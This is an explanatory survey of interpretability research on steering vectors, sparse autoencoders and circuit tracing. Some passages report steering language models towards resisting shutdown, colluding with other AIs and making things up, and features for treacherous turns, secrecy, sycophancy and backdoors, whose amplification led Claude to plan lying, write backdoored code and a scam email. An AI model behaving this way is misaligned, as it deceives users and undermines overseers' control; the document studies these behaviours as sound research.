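Activation addition uses the same subtraction on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With that vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A single pair is quick to try, but the vector includes accidental differences between the two prompts, which averaging over many pairs would reduce. Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of three completions for each example they show. Anthropic's later vectors for character traits and emotions build on the same idea, while steering with SAE features uses directions from the SAE's dictionary.

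### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them. Turner and colleagues made a vector that gets the 48-layer GPT-2 XL to write about weddings. It worked at the first layer but worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. A vector for conspiracy theories, a more abstract subject, worked better at layer 23.

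CAA worked best at around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Panickssery and colleagues also plotted the smaller model's activations on refusal questions in two dimensions. Refusals and compliant answers formed separate groups from layer 10, but not at layer 9. A vector made at layer 13 also worked at other layers, until its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the information by then. Their search used the same strength at every layer, although activations grow from layer to layer, so it may have missed better combinations of layer and strength.

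The effect of a steering vector also depends on the token positions where it is added. Activation addition starts at the first token of the prompt. Turner and colleagues found that later positions gave a stronger effect, but that changing the last one reliably broke the syntax. CAA adds its vector at every position after the prompt, which limits how strong the vector can be at each position before the quality of the text drops.

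Adding a steering vector at too high a strength makes the model's output incoherent. At a strength of 100, one wedding vector made GPT-2 XL write "I don't know what i n the being of it. This is my wedding". The workable range can still be wide. A vector for anger worked at strength 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to.

Steering that is strong enough to be useful can also make text less fluent. Turner and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 continue negative film reviews. The love–hate vector raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%, but it also raised the text's perplexity, measured with another language model, from 6.1 to 15.2. Some of that increase is unavoidable because positive continuations of negative reviews are unusual.

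Steering can also make a model less helpful. Li and colleagues steered only the outputs of the 48 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell as the steering got stronger. A strongly steered model often replied "I have no comment", which is never false but rarely helps. At a well-chosen strength, steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gains on two other question sets were much smaller, at 4.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

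### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours, using between 290 and 1,000 questions for each, many of them from Anthropic's existing evaluations. They tested each vector on 50 new questions. They also compared it with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter chat model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour:

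| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
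| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The paper's name for the fifth behaviour is "Survival Instinct", but a high score means that the model accepts being switched off.

The vector alone beat the prompt alone for four behaviours and lost for three. The combination was best for five. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. The prompts were one-sentence instructions, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better ones might have had more effect. The results were even closer when Li and colleagues compared prompting and steering on LLaMA. Putting example answers in the prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, steering gave 43.5%, and the two together gave 51.4%.

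To test whether the multiple-choice results carried over to ordinary writing, Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 0 to 10. They compared CAA with finetuning, or further training, on the same questions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, finetuning alone scored higher than the vector alone for five of the seven behaviours. For accepting shutdown, for example, the model scored 4.75 with neither, 5.66 with the vector and 8.86 with finetuning. Adding the vector to the finetuned model raised some scores further, but it lowered the refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42.

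The vector did better on sycophancy, raising the rating from 0.58 to 1.26, while finetuning lowered it to zero. Panickssery and colleagues thought this was because finetuning had failed to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text. But the finetuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, so it hadn't learned the behaviour there either. The researchers also didn't tune the training settings. CAA's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning took ten minutes on two.

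To check for side effects, they tested the model on general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, cut down to two options each. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. Guessing would give 0.5, though, so a drop to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

### What a successful push proves

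If adding a vector makes a model write about weddings, the change in its activations caused the change in its text. Li and colleagues showed that the choice of direction matters. In one comparison on LLaMA, the combined score rose from 30.5% to 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the direction from a trained probe, and 42.3% with the difference of means. The probe's direction was the best at separating true answers from false ones, but it wasn't the best for changing the answers.

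Turner and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector acts like an extra word in the prompt. Putting "weddings" in front of a sentence and adding the wedding vector improved GPT-2 XL's predictions on wedding-related text by similar amounts. But the word raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged, so the vector's effect seems more selective.

None of these tests shows that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered. Strong steering, like the noise in the Space Needle experiment, may move activations outside their normal range. The vector can also include any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts.

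Turner and colleagues made one vector by subtracting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". When they added it to GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that people flock to the Vatican to see the tower. This shows that the vector can redirect the answer, but the model may normally look up the tower's location differently. The same pair of prompts had no such effect on a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues limit their causal claim to the contexts they examined.

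There is some evidence that models also use these directions in ordinary text. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2's activations pointed along the refusal vector at phrases such as "I cannot help". Vectors made from the base model, which had no chat training, also steered the chat model. But the first result is a correlation, and the second shows only that adding a vector changes the model's behavior.

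A better test would remove the direction on ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour weakens. Removing the direction means subtracting just enough of the steering vector to bring the dot product to zero, which is $0.4v$ in the three-number example. Subtracting all of $v$ took the dot product from 2 to −3, which pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

CAA's published results were averages, which can hide answers that moved the wrong way. If a vector raises six answers by 3 points each and lowers four by 1, the average still rises by 1.4. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore looked at individual inputs, using 40 sets of questions and two models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion.

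For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer showing the behaviour. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector works on that question and negative if it has the opposite effect. In several sets of questions, almost half had a negative slope.

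The answer format explained part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better when it was "Yes". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words when making the vectors, so balancing the data doesn't prevent this bias. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may not correspond to a single direction, or may be several behaviours under one name.

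Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and vectors that had worked well on the original prompts mostly still did. The rank correlation between how well vectors worked on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Although this link was weak, it is a drawback for the method because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Tan and colleagues tested the vectors only on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't establish how often steering backfires in free text.

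*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points to another source of inconsistency in CAA, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. In the three-number example, activations with dot products of 2 and 7 would end at 7 and 12. One remedy is to set the value along the direction instead of adding to it.

A follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), looks for the causes of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute the vector. It reports that steering is more reliable when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations are clearly separated. Researchers can measure both properties before steering the model.

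## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and steering with their features (2024)

To make a steering vector from contrasting prompts, a researcher has to know in advance which behaviour to look for. An SAE could find directions that nobody had thought of, but in 2023 the published SAEs had been trained on models too small to have learned much. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and steered it with the features they found.

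Anthropic's researchers trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They also suspected that large models spread a single feature over several MLP layers. The outputs of those layers add up in the residual stream, so an SAE trained there may recover the whole feature.

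The SAEs had the same basic design as in the one-layer experiment, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. There were three:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many live features. In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

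### Choosing the size and length of training

The computation needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With a fixed compute budget, an SAE with more features therefore has to train on less data. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of feature count and training steps, and recorded the lowest loss they reached at each budget.

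The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of training compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these relationships, known as scaling laws, to choose the number of training steps for the largest SAE. It also extrapolated the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) from smaller runs.

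This procedure finds the SAE with the lowest loss, which isn't necessarily the one with the most useful features. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the team recommended the method to other groups but warned that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may break down at large scale.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

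One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the text refers to the bridge when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the feature changes the model's output accordingly.

The researchers had used Unicode as a simple test for Arabic script, but no such test exists for a bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 examples that activated the feature matched its description. The examples with strong activations all matched well. Weaker activations also occurred on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The model may use a weak activation for a related idea, or the SAE may not have separated the features cleanly.

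The feature also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge itself rather than particular words.

It is harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, and the researchers had no rigorous way to do it at scale. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every version. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next most active features responded to the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks.

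To test the influence of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers set it to 10 times the highest value they had seen in the training data. Claude then described itself as the bridge. The researchers had interpreted the feature only from texts on which it was active, and they tested it on prompts where it normally wasn't, so the result independently supports their interpretation.

They had chosen this feature because it was easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they repeated the automated scoring from the one-layer experiment on 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Features again scored significantly higher. For 82% of the features they checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

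### Setting a feature to a chosen value

Feature steering replaces one feature's activation with a value that the researcher chooses:

1. Run the encoder on the residual stream to get the feature activations.
2. Decode them, and subtract this reconstruction from the original activation. The remainder is the reconstruction error.
3. Set one feature to the chosen value and leave the others alone.
4. Decode again.
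5. Add the error from step 2 to the new reconstruction, and run the rest of the model on the result.

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token position, including those in the user's prompt. Without the error, the model would lose everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, and its behaviour would change even if nobody altered a feature.

For example, the three-feature SAE from the one-layer section encoded $x = (3, 1)$ as $f = (1.8, 0, 0)$ and reconstructed it as $(2.8, 1)$, leaving an error of $(0.2, 0)$. If a researcher sets feature 2, whose direction is $(-0.5, 0.87)$, to 4, the new reconstruction is $(0.8, 4.48)$, and adding the error gives $(1, 4.48)$.

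The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so the whole procedure is equivalent to

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where $c$ is the chosen value. If the feature is inactive, as it is on most tokens, this adds a fixed vector, $c\,d_i$, as contrastive activation addition always does. If the feature is already active, it adds less. Setting feature 1 to 4 in the example adds only 2.2 times its direction, because the feature was already at 1.8.

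The bigger difference is that the SAE learns its directions without labelled examples, and researchers find out afterwards what they respond to.

Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with difference-of-means vectors on seven concepts, making each vector from only one or two positive and negative examples. The vectors steered about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but only the features worked for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The comparison favours features because the researchers picked concepts on which feature steering had already succeeded. Contrastive activation addition also normally uses hundreds of examples, and the researchers acknowledge that vectors made from more data might do as well as features or better.

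The useful steering strengths varied by feature but were usually between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. Interesting effects typically required values outside the feature's normal range. The researchers suspect this is because related features usually become active together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

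For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical answers. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

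Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise, but it made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers to most questions.

### Features for bugs and for intermediate steps

Other features were more abstract. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers set the feature to a high value on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

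Some features corresponded to steps in a chain of reasoning. To complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, to California and then to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

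A feature's activation was a poor guide to its importance. On the Bryant prompt, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and the California feature was 97th. Across this prompt and another, activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of removing a feature, while attribution, a fast estimate of that effect, had a correlation of 0.81. The researchers call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that the relevant computation on those prompts happened before or after the middle layer, where a dictionary for that layer can't show it.

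### Features related to safety

There were too many features to inspect one by one, so the researchers mostly searched by giving Claude prompts on a topic, listing the active features and discarding those also active on contrasting prompts. They found features for insecure code, backdoors (hidden ways into a program), sycophantic praise, manipulation, secrecy, and developing biological weapons. Features connected with seeking power included one for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, one for "treacherous turns", and one for AI that improves itself.

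Many of these features changed Claude's behaviour in the expected way:

| Feature | Setting (multiple of maximum) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5 | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
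| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it couldn't forget a word |

Turning up the backdoor feature made Claude write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. Turning up the scam email feature made it write a scam email, which its training normally prevents.

The test of the internal conflict feature began with a request that Claude forget a word. A transformer can't delete a word from the text it is processing, but Claude normally claimed to have done so. With the feature turned up, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. It is encouraging that steering corrected a false statement here, but the test used only one prompt.

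Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of such features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a model trained on many stories about betrayal will probably represent betrayal. Many of the examples that activated the treacherous turn feature most strongly were about people and companies, such as a platform that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market.

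A feature for a harmful subject can be part of a safe response. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, a feature for harmful content contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's refusal. Questions about Claude itself activated features for dangerous AI, consciousness and ghosts, but the model might use the dangerous AI feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless. The researchers thought it more important to learn when the features are active than to know that they exist, and they say their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

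### Measuring the side effects

Most of this evidence came from individual conversations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured how steering with 29 features, all related to social bias or political ideology, affected answers to multiple-choice questions. MMLU tested general knowledge, PubMedQA tested medical knowledge, and the BBQ benchmark covered nine kinds of social bias. Two further sets of questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

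The researchers tried nine steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on the knowledge questions stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If the units are the same as in the earlier paper, the bridge test, at a strength of 10, was well outside the stable range. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, also found that steering lowered general performance.

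Within the usable range, some effects were as expected. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also had what Anthropic calls an off-target effect, increasing the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature specifically about immigration increased that share by only 3.9 points.

Another example was the gender bias awareness feature, which responds to discussions of gender imbalances in professions. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows that without steering, Claude completed a sentence about a nurse with both "he" and "she". In the earlier paper, turning the feature up had produced mostly female pronouns. In the October study, raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label describes the texts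 on which the feature is active, so turning it up won't necessarily make the model less biased.

Raising two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ.

The study covers only 29 of the model's millions of features, and its estimates are noisy because the model answered each question only 10 times. Steering also affected how Claude processed the question, not only how it wrote the answer. In preliminary tests, ordinary prompting was about as effective and as well targeted as feature steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had shown that a feature can control behaviour, but it did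 not establish that a feature's label predicts all of its effects.

### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. A dictionary had a 50% chance of having a feature for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

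A combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State could together identify New York City. But Templeton and colleagues think they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than a complete set would contain. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude.

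As in the one-layer experiment, the researchers couldn't tell whether a dictionary struck the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. The text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, which is how people use Claude. Using the residual stream helps only with features spread over earlier layers, since it doesn't yet contain what later layers will add. The dictionary also doesn't explain what determines which information attention heads move, so even a complete set of features wouldn't fully explain the model.

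Two further problems, dead features and shrinkage, were faults of the SAEs themselves. Other groups soon found ways to reduce both.

### Replacing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it depends on the strength of the active features, not just their number. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and set the number of active features directly. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to zero and is trained only to reduce the reconstruction error.

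To check for shrinkage, they kept the same features active and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the activations ReLU SAEs had produced, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias.

OpenAI researchers trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They reduced the number of dead features by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

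The SAE still lost a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE looks better on the measure used in the one-layer experiment, the share of the loss recovered, where it scored 98.2%. Many features, especially in GPT-4, also still responded to unrelated things.

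A fixed $k$ has a drawback too, because a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the encoder gives 2 for a feature that is really present and 0.2 for one that is only registering interference. The functions treat them as follows:

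| Function | Output for 0.2 | Output for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 | 2 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| TopK, keeping one of the two | 0 | 2 |

With a ReLU, a bias that removes the interference also weakens the real feature. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this.

JumpReLU SAEs have a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. This makes the thresholds harder to train, because a tiny change in one usually switches no features on or off and so leaves the loss unchanged. Over many activations, though, a slightly higher threshold does switch off a few borderline features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the effect from encoder outputs that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if switching one of these features off would add more than $\lambda$ to the reconstruction error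 on average, and raises it otherwise.

The researchers tested SAEs with about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, and often slightly more accurately. Five people rated 405 features and found the different types of SAE about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had a few features that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

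Anthropic's team also reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that TopK SAEs balanced reconstruction accuracy and sparsity significantly better than its standard SAEs. Better reconstruction did not reduce the number of features that people have to examine.

### One set of features for a whole turn

If 300 features are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has 300,000 feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described this as a continuing problem for researchers who use SAEs to study transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, proposed averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and training the SAE on the average:

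$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Averaging favours properties that persist. In a turn of 100 tokens, a direction with a value of 1 on every token averages 1, while a direction with a value of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest averages 0.1.

Der and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used a form of TopK that allowed an average of 128 active features per turn in the turn-averaged SAE, and per token in the ordinary SAE used for comparison. In one example, the assistant said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's top features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had features for wrong answers to number puzzles and for confidently stating incorrect facts. The researchers chose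 this example because it showed the contrast well.

In a broader test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged list of features to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from 10 using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Ordinary features often reveal specific words, which makes a turn easier to recognise.

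The turn-averaged SAE can't recover those details. On individual tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the average squared length of the activations, so an SAE that always returned zero would have done better. Der and colleagues also trained a combined SAE to reconstruct the turn's average from half of its features and each token from all of them. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the 0.097 and 0.162 of the two specialised SAEs.

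## Circuit tracing: how an attribution graph is made (2024 to 2025)

An SAE shows which features are in an activation, but not how the model computed that activation. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, for example, switching features off one at a time couldn't show whether the Lakers feature had helped activate the California feature, because the SAE covered only one layer.

Training SAEs on several layers only partly solves this. At least one MLP sits between an early feature and a later one, and the early feature usually affects many of that MLP's neurons. Each neuron is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1.5)$. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the neuron outputs 0, so the feature has no effect. If feature 2 is also active at strength 1, the output is 0.5, and removing feature 1 would return it to 0. A researcher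 would have to work this out for thousands of neurons, and again for every prompt.

### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It is built like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). With a transcoder in place of each MLP, features connect through fixed weights instead of through neurons. The weight between two features is large if the direction the earlier one writes is close to the direction the later one detects.

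Using one transcoder per layer still gives long chains of features, because models often repeat or strengthen the same information over many layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features.

Anthropic had already worked on this repetition in 2024 with crosscoders, sparse dictionaries whose features can each read from and write to several layers. This lets a single feature represent a concept that persists through the model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the crosscoder and the transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3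 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

### Equations and training

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the MLP's output. The CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ converts the activations at layer $\ell'$ into their contribution to the prediction for layer $\ell$. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is the sum of the contributions from layers 1, 2 and 3.

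Training minimises a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The vector $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end, so its length measures how much the feature writes to all layers together.

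The function tanh levels off at 1. If $c$ times the decoder length is 1, the penalty is $0.10\lambda$ for an activation of 0.1, $0.76\lambda$ for an activation of 1, and almost exactly $\lambda$ for an activation of 10. This penalty therefore does little to shrink strong activations, unlike the L1 penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. The ratio of decoder weights in a CLT to those in a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features is roughly half the number of layers. The team estimates that training a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training data,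 they estimate 3,844 hours.

### A replacement for the model on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of the original model's MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions and call the result the replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model (not Haiku), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by covering only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

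A replacement that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers therefore build a more accurate version for each prompt they study, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention weights and its normalisation factors (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it).
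2. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Even a CLT that had learned nothing would match, because the error terms would make up for everything it missed, so the match alone is no evidence that the CLT is good. The size and influence of the error terms show how much the CLT has left unexplained.

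Holding attention and normalisation fixed removes every nonlinear step except the features' own thresholds. A feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph.

### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Each edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

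$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_\ell\, W_{enc,t}$$

$a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two nodes. The sum covers every layer from the source's layer, $\ell_s$, to the one before the target's layer, $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a vector written at layer $\ell$ reaches the target, either by staying in the residual stream or by moving between positions through the fixed attention heads. The last factor, $W_{enc,t}$, is the pattern the target detects.

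The worked example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". One node in its graph is a group of features that make the model say "Austin". The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation, and treat each group as one feature:

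| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dallas | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 7.0 |

If the threshold of "say Austin" is 1, its activation is 7. Setting Texas to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged would reduce the total to 3, so "say Austin" would still be active. Setting Texas to −5 would reduce the total to −1, and "say Austin" would switch off.

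### Pruning and grouping

About a hundred features are active at each token position, so even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target node. They then calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying these shares along every path from the node to the output and adding up the products.

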